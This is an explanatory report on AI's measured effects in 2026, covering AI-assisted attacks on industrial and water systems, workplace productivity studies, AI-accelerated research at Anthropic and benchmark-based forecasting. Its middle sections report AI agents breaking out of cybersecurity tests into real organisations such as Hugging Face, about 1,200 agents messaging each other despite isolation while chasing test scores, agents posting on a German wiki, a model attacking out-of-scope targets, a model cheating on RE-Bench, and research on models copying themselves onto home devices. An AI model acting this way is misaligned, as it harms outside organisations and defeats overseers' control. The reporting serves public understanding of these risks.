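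A failed attack can still damage industrial equipment. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller permanently disabled, according to Kovacs's *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (2026). An attacker who wanted to control the device would have failed, but a factory that depended on it would still have lost the controller. A model's low success rate is therefore less reassuring for industrial equipment than for an office computer.

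The cybersecurity company Frenos tested only how well AI models plan attacks. It gave ten models information about simulated industrial targets and asked them for the steps to particular objectives. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) reports that three other models, which Frenos also placed at the frontier, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

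Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the weaker ones lacked ability or refused to help. The company acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and said the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one might have raised the scores. The 90% figure is good evidence that some models can plan an attack once somebody supplies the information, but it doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a real waterworks would succeed.

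### The intrusion in Monterrey

An attacker broke into the water utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico but never reached its controls. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Investigators know an unusual amount about AI's role because the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

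Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote attack tools, tested them and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Claude supplied that knowledge, and within hours of entering the office network, it recognised the server that led towards the industrial controls.

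In both the laboratory and Monterrey, AI helped with work for which an attacker would normally need an industrial specialist. The Booz Allen models crossed the boundary, while Claude got the attacker only as far as a password-protected login. We can't tell from one failed attempt how often such logins keep attackers out, and a utility with a weaker password might have fared much worse.

Dragos concluded that the models had added no new capability specific to industrial equipment. It said it had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI capable of disrupting infrastructure, and that some public discussion had exaggerated the danger. Dragos sells industrial security, so it has little commercial reason to play down the threat. But its assessment dates from May 2026, and attackers have gained better tools since.

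### How much attackers now leave to AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A few of the attempts succeeded. According to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, although the model sometimes invented login credentials. The estimate doesn't show how much of the outcome AI caused, because the whole campaign could have depended on the 10–20% that people did.

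People had even less to do in a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker sent AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters each, and within about three weeks the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. The researcher Snorre Fagerland estimated that the operation cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each successful breach, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites*. This implies about 100 successful breaches, or about 8% of the sites.

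The agents averaged about 23 hours per successful breach, or 2,300 hours for 100 breaches, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. An 8% success rate would be a low benchmark score, but it is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which sites are breached. The known damage was modest. The farm machinery maker Deere found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the attack had affected only a separate product support website.

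In November Google reported what it called the first case of attackers automating the discovery and use of software flaws with no human involved at any stage. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the AI agent attacked popular web applications, and Google found stolen data on the agent's server. Google also said that attackers' AI tools tend to favor speed over stealth, which makes them easier to detect. Web applications are much more uniform than waterworks, so success against web applications is weak evidence that similar attacks would succeed against waterworks.

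### Floods, fires and spoiled food

The table sets the laboratory test beside four events from 2026.

| Event | Evidence that AI took part | Effect on physical equipment or property |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen laboratory test | Models carried out the attack under supervision | A robotic arm moved, after human approval |
| Monterrey water utility | Recovered files show that Claude did most of the technical work | None found |
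| French shops | No public proof | Fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food at about 700 sites |
| Water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states | No public attribution | Pressure loss and flooding |
| British gas-turbine plant | No public attribution | Four days offline |

Only one of the real events has clear evidence of AI involvement, and it had no physical effect. The French fires were clearly physical harm, but the British plant's four days offline count as physical harm only if equipment was damaged or somebody was hurt.

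On the night of 11 October, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French supermarkets and other food shops and made it warm up. The attack caused at least 15 fires and tens of millions of euros in damage, according to Cluley's *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France*. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Iran denies responsibility. The French authorities said the same campaign had moderate effects on several small hydroelectric plants. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that a separate attack in early November caused refrigeration to fail at a major French blood bank, where staff had to act quickly to save samples.

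An Israeli cybersecurity expert told the American broadcaster NPR that he thought AI had helped attackers quickly work out how to disrupt industrial refrigeration. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli report from December, includes his opinion and describes possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has proved that the model was used in the attacks.

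The circumstantial evidence is stronger than one expert's opinion. The intelligence company Recorded Future found that a group it considers a likely part of Shahid Kaveh had moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on the group's own infrastructure, and was still targeting industrial controllers in late October. But IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) notes that Recorded Future had not independently tied that infrastructure to the French attacks. An experiment by the Israeli security company Claroty makes AI's help plausible. According to ynet, Claroty's researchers used AI to reproduce work on industrial refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, when the original work had taken about six months.

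The main reason for doubt is that the attack seems to have been easy. Many of the controllers were old models that no longer received security updates, and the head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed weak passwords and equipment left exposed to the internet. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said that a 15-year-old could have done it, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Competing chains had bought the same equipment, so one method could work in hundreds of shops. That removes much of the difficulty Lee described. Ordinary software can repeat the same action hundreds of times, so the number of shops is poor evidence of AI.

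Attackers were tampering with physical equipment before they had capable AI models. According to nathanhammer, intruders made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for at least half an hour in January 2024. Hindustan Times mentions attacks on supermarket refrigeration in 2022 and counts more than 20 confirmed attacks on refrigeration systems in 2026, many of them linked to pro-Russian groups. If AI did contribute to the attack in France, it may have made the attack quicker or larger, but the fires might have happened without it. To find out, investigators would need something like the Monterrey files, which showed what the attacker had asked AI to do and what happened next, and they may never get it. An attacker who logs in to an exposed control panel "leaves almost nothing behind", said Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne. Finding no trace of AI is therefore only weak evidence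 that it wasn't used.

In August 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and others jointly warned that hackers were using AI to target Siemens industrial controllers in critical American sectors, according to Kovacs's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (2026). The warning makes it less safe to assume that AI had no role in the year's attacks on water utilities, but it doesn't connect AI with a particular flood. For example, more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota came under attack on 26 and 27 July, and Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* reports that Iran is suspected but doesn't mention AI.

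### Agents that left their tests

The attackers in Mexico and France intended to break in, but in several other cases in 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

The largest known case began on 11 July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

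Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or with the software it distributes, according to Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026).

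Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July. Two of its released models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the immediate fault was in the test setup, which was misconfigured.

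During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public as well as public files. A HuffPost Greece article based partly on Reuters reporting calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Access to non-public files is a security failure even if nobody misuses them, but it is very different from interrupting a patient's treatment.

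Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes a milder case, in which researchers found 18,000 posts by agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to communicate with one another. Just before that story broke, human saboteurs physically attacked power infrastructure in Germany by much simpler means.

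Although these incidents happened during testing, their effects spread outside the tests, so they are more than demonstrations of what AI can do, like the Booz Allen experiment. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, its credentials were real, and its staff had to deal with an actual intrusion. The intrusion harmed an institution, so it counts as a deployed harm. It isn't a physical harm, because nobody was injured and no equipment was damaged.

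The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment in a simulation, so no outside organisation was harmed. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result demonstrates a capability rather than actual harm, and it is more useful than most such demonstrations because it gives a rate.

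There is no such rate for the real breaches because the companies did not disclose how many comparable tests ended without incident. The agents were also working on cybersecurity tasks, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often agents would break into computer systems while doing other work, such as booking flights.

The damage was also limited because the agents reached computers that held data, not ones that controlled physical equipment. Some plants are now connecting AI to equipment that could cause physical harm. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Among the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could, Help Net Security reports. An agent with that access, or an attacker who took it over, wouldn't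 need to break into another system to affect the equipment. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, recommends that the control system reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast values can change and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. Those checks would work whether a bad command came from an attacker, a faulty model or an operator's mistake.

### Models that copy themselves

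Shutting down the computers that run an agent normally stops it, but Anthropic argued on 12 October 2026 that this may soon not be enough. Its researchers studied whether AI models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without human help. They concluded that small models might be able to do this within months, possibly by the end of 2026, on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Such a system would probably spread slowly, but nobody could shut it down from one central point, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

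Outside experts broadly accepted that this could happen but questioned how much the experiment had shown. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the devices in Anthropic's emulated network were trivial to break into and that real ones might be much harder. He also disputed the term "self-replicating", because a worm copies itself in full onto each machine, whereas Anthropic's setup divided the model between devices. He expects a real version to install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

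The second objection is partly about wording, since a network of hijacked devices could be hard to remove whether or not each one held a full copy of the model. The first is more serious, because a model that can install itself on an unlocked device may not be able to get into a locked one. Critics made a similar complaint about an earlier study by the research group Palisade. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

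Experts raised another objection to the earlier research in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They said large models occupy hundreds of gigabytes, so copying one across a monitored company network would create conspicuous traffic. This objection applies less well to Anthropic's research, because Anthropic's warning is about small models on home devices, where there is less to copy and usually nobody monitoring the traffic.

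Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027 rather than the end of 2026, but said Anthropic may know more about forthcoming research than he does. A difference of less than a year matters little to a manufacturer whose ovens will be in kitchens for ten years.

Even a successful replicator might do no physical harm. In 2016, criminals used the Mirai network, which they had built from hijacked cameras and routers, to knock major websites offline across parts of the United States and Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue. The criminals used the devices for their internet connections, and most of the devices had no moving parts. An intruder who can run software on an oven or a freezer, however, may be able to change its temperature, depending on how the manufacturer built it. Anthropic's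 proposed defences include banning easily guessed default passwords, as Britain already does for household devices. France's cybersecurity agency found weak passwords, among other faults, in the supermarket refrigerators.

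## Work, output and employment

Millions of people use AI at work, so researchers can time them, count what they produce and look up what they earn. This provides far more data than the few intrusions and injuries that investigators have traced to AI. The gains researchers find depend heavily on what they measure. Large gains on single tasks tend to become smaller gains in finished products, and economists have had trouble finding any gains in wages.

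### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers for a trial, which it described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, on open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with one of Anthropic's Claude models.

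Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. That estimate was off by roughly 40 percentage points, so people who say in surveys that AI saves them time may actually be working more slowly with it.

This was a hard case for AI because the programmers often had knowledge of their code that the model lacked, and they had to write prompts, wait for replies and check them. The result is weak evidence about beginners or later models. The 95% confidence interval for the added time was 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been too small to matter.

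METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, although chance could explain either. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers had become unwilling to work without AI.

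Some of the programmers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. To see how this affects the estimate, suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 23%. If she submits all 60 of the first kind but only 20 of the second, the average saving on the submitted tasks is about 16%. If she holds back all 40, it is 5%.

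Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR can assign only the tasks it receives. The comparison would still be fair for those tasks, but they wouldn't represent her work as a whole. After assignment, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If they mostly gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks finished without AI were easier than those finished with it, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

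METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, but it doesn't know how much higher the true figure is. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took, and those errors could raise or lower the estimate. Having each person work either always or never with AI would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI might be even less willing to join the study.

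### Earlier gains in writing and customer support

Researchers had found clear gains in simpler work two years earlier. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices improved by 34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

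The models in both studies are long out of date, but the difference between novices and experienced agents may help explain METR's first result, since METR recruited experts. The work also differed. A press release is finished once the text is good, and answering customers is most of a support agent's job. Writing code is only part of a programmer's work, because the new code also has to fit into a large project.

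### From faster coding to finished software

Suppose coding takes up 30% of a software team's time and AI doubles its speed. Coding then needs only 15% of the original time, so the team saves 15% and can do about 18% more work in the same hours (1/0.85). More generally, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls to

1 − s + s/k

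of what it was. If the team coded ten times as fast, it would save 27% of its time. Even instant coding would save only 30%, which is enough for 43% more work, because design, testing, review and meetings would still take as long as they do now.

A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues reported 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Someone has to review each proposal, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests. If reviewers accepted 70% of proposals before and 50% afterwards, 2.09 times as many proposals would yield only about 1.5 times as many accepted changes, and reviewers would have more than twice as many proposals to read.

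Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, which implies up to about twice as much coding activity per release (2.8/1.3). Each release might contain more features, the code might be longer than it needs to be, or programmers might be starting more projects that they never finish. Agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index, which requires complete projects, suggest that finishing is often the harder part.

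The research found that downloads did not rise in line with the amount of new software. The extra software may still have been useful, because new programs can take time to gain users and some are valuable to only a few people. But a company that counted lines of code would have concluded that AI had transformed its business, even if its number of customers had not changed.

### Pay and jobs

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. But chatbots had no detectable effect on their earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

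Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. A 3% productivity gain would therefore raise pay by 0.1% to 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect. The records are good evidence against large effects on pay in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common, but they don't rule out small ones. Because the study compared people who had jobs, it also provides little evidence about people who weren't hired.

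Young people looking for their first job may be the most affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the first in a series of Stanford studies, examined the payroll records of millions of American workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. A relative decline can also come from slower hiring in one occupation and faster hiring in another, so the figure doesn't mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs.

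Critics question the timing, because American technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates were rising sharply before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Either could have reduced the hiring of junior programmers. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing occupations within the same company at the same time, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's staff equally. But a shock that hits junior programmers hardest would still affect the results, and a company that has hired too many programmers may well stop recruiting juniors first.

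In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole American workforce and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford result. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 1% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by 0.13%. A fall that small would be very hard to see in national figures, even though it could be a serious problem for recent graduates.

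### Adoption and national productivity

Most companies have been slow to use AI in their main business. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the share considerably, so newer figures aren't comparable with these. The survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised all its work around AI.

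Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American workers, rather than firms, in November 2024. Workers who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. The average saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4% of hours, which the economists estimated could raise productivity by 1.1%. These savings were self-reported, and the programmers in METR's study had badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

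Forecasts of the effect on the whole economy use similar multiplication. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that within ten years AI would take over or assist with tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, at an average cost saving of 14.4%. The product is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same method and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. They differ over how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each one. Acemoglu based his savings figure on early experiments, including the ones on writing and customer support, so it could be too low for later models. It could also be too high, because those experiments measured tasks that suited AI well.

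Recent productivity growth hasn't settled the dispute. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's benefits had begun to appear in the statistics, because American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade. A large effect from AI could explain this, but one year of growth is weak evidence. Productivity also rises when companies cut staff or buy better equipment unrelated to AI, and building data centres adds to measured output before anyone knows whether the AI they run will make other businesses more productive.

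### AI companies as their own customers

If faster work on tasks leads to faster progress anywhere, it should do so early at AI companies, whose staff build the tools and get the newest models first. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

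METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold increase in code could mean for a researcher's overall productivity. It assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI didn't help with anything else. In a standard economic model known as Cobb-Douglas, output would then be proportional to

√(amount of code × amount of other work),

so eight times as much code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, the bottleneck formula applies, and coding eight times as fast would make the researcher only 1.8 times as productive. METR's own estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It would also be too high if AI uses more code than a person would for the same purpose.

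Anthropic's staff give much larger figures. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In a May 2026 review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one, and had recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

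Anthropic measures how fast its models improve as part of its safety policy. It would reach the policy's threshold for automated research if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if it observed or expected two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

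In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR was then partway through an 11-week examination of the company's internal data, which ended in late October. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, it estimated the overall speed-up at about 2 times, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

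METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2 times. That effect is large, but far smaller than the staff's estimates of their own gains suggest.

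Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and said it was hard to know exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

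Like most test scores, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Infobae reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the research that produced the models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic warned in its October share-sale filing that misaligned AI could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into later models, and that the company's monitoring doesn't cover every use.

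Anthropic then amended the filing twice. In the first amendment, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The basis it gave, as quoted by Zinner, was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than anything its current models had already shown.

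The filing doesn't claim that Anthropic has measured a doubling. One day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy also counts progress that the company only expects. The November determination doesn't necessarily contradict the September finding either, and the measured pace had been close to the limit for months. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

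Investors have little basis for judging this expectation, since Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that fails. This gives Anthropic a motive to sound optimistic about the pace of progress. But a company selling shares also has a legal motive to disclose risks early, because investors can sue over risks it left out.

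## How forecasters turn test scores into dates

A forecaster who uses test scores to predict when AI will be able to do a job has to assume how fast scores will rise, which score is high enough, and how long after reaching that score AI will be able to do the job. The best-documented forecast of this kind is the one behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI becoming superintelligent, which a small group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025.

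*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the calculations behind the story's early dates. It forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the story this happens in March 2027. AI that can do the coding for AI research could speed up everything that follows, including the arrival of more dangerous systems.

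### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland puts more weight on a method called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with a test that AI is close to mastering, then adds time for everything the test leaves out.

The test was RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, such as making a program that trains models run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Human experts with eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming it would level off at about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

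Next they listed the differences between RE-Bench and the work of an engineer at an AI company, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, closing each gap would take. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians, and the last row is a simple sum.

| What AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
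| Complete tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without a score or ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialise in the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

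The third row covers one of the main reasons test scores differ from results in use. Agents working on RE-Bench can check their scores at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real projects have no such score. Lifland admitted that fast progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. Jurkovic first estimated the gap between the two at 12 to 24 months, then supposed that AI able to do very long tasks would already have closed about half of it. That seems to leave 6 to 12 months, yet his median estimate was 3 months.

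Each estimate also has a range. Lifland's 80% range for the third row was 0.8 to 45 months. He and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the range's two limits, here √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months. A computer draws a value for every gap, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws are correlated, so when one gap is hard to close in a run, others tend to be hard too. Because of the long tails, the median total is higher than the sum of the medians.

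The last major step accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and that the speed-up would grow exponentially until then. He attributed about half of AI progress to computing power, which he assumed AI would not accelerate. If AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start, his 42.5 months of progress take about 28 calendar months.

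The published simulation had a bug that made the intermediate speed-ups too large. Halfway through, it would have used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the correct 1.87. With the bug, the same 42.5 months take only about 22. Lifland's median date for saturating RE-Bench was around the start of 2027, and adding 22 months gives a rough estimate of late 2028, close to his published median of December 2028. The full simulation also included slower growth in computing power from 2029 and a short lead for models that companies hadn't yet released.

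*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch used the same method and got January 2032, which its forecasters moved to November 2033 after considering other factors. The forecasts differ largely because they assume different sizes for the gaps, which nobody can measure because the systems that would close them don't exist yet. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* says people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The same piece replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. That may be true, but one forecast allows 5.5 months for surprises, in its "anything else" row, and another allows 14.7.

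### Extending the time horizon

In the simpler method, forecasters take METR's time horizon, choose a length that they think would be long enough, and count the doublings needed to reach it. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months of work would be enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks of about six months, but he set the threshold on METR's tasks 20 times higher, at 10 years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length.

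METR had extended an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes equally long, but Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how many months each curve takes if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their median estimate. These figures don't account for costs or for AI speeding up research.

| Curve | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
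|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by 28 months on the steady curve, but by only 8 on the accelerating one. Anyone who accepts the accelerating curve can therefore be badly wrong about how good AI needs to be and still get much the same date.

Newer data have not removed this sensitivity. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a month of work, or 167 hours. If the horizon is h hours and doubles every d months, the wait is

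d × log₂(167 / h).

Reaching that length takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, or 5.75 from 3.1 hours. Recent estimates of the doubling time, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, are about four months, while the average since 2019 is about seven.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours, at 50% success | 14 months | 24 months |
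| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 23 months | 40 months |

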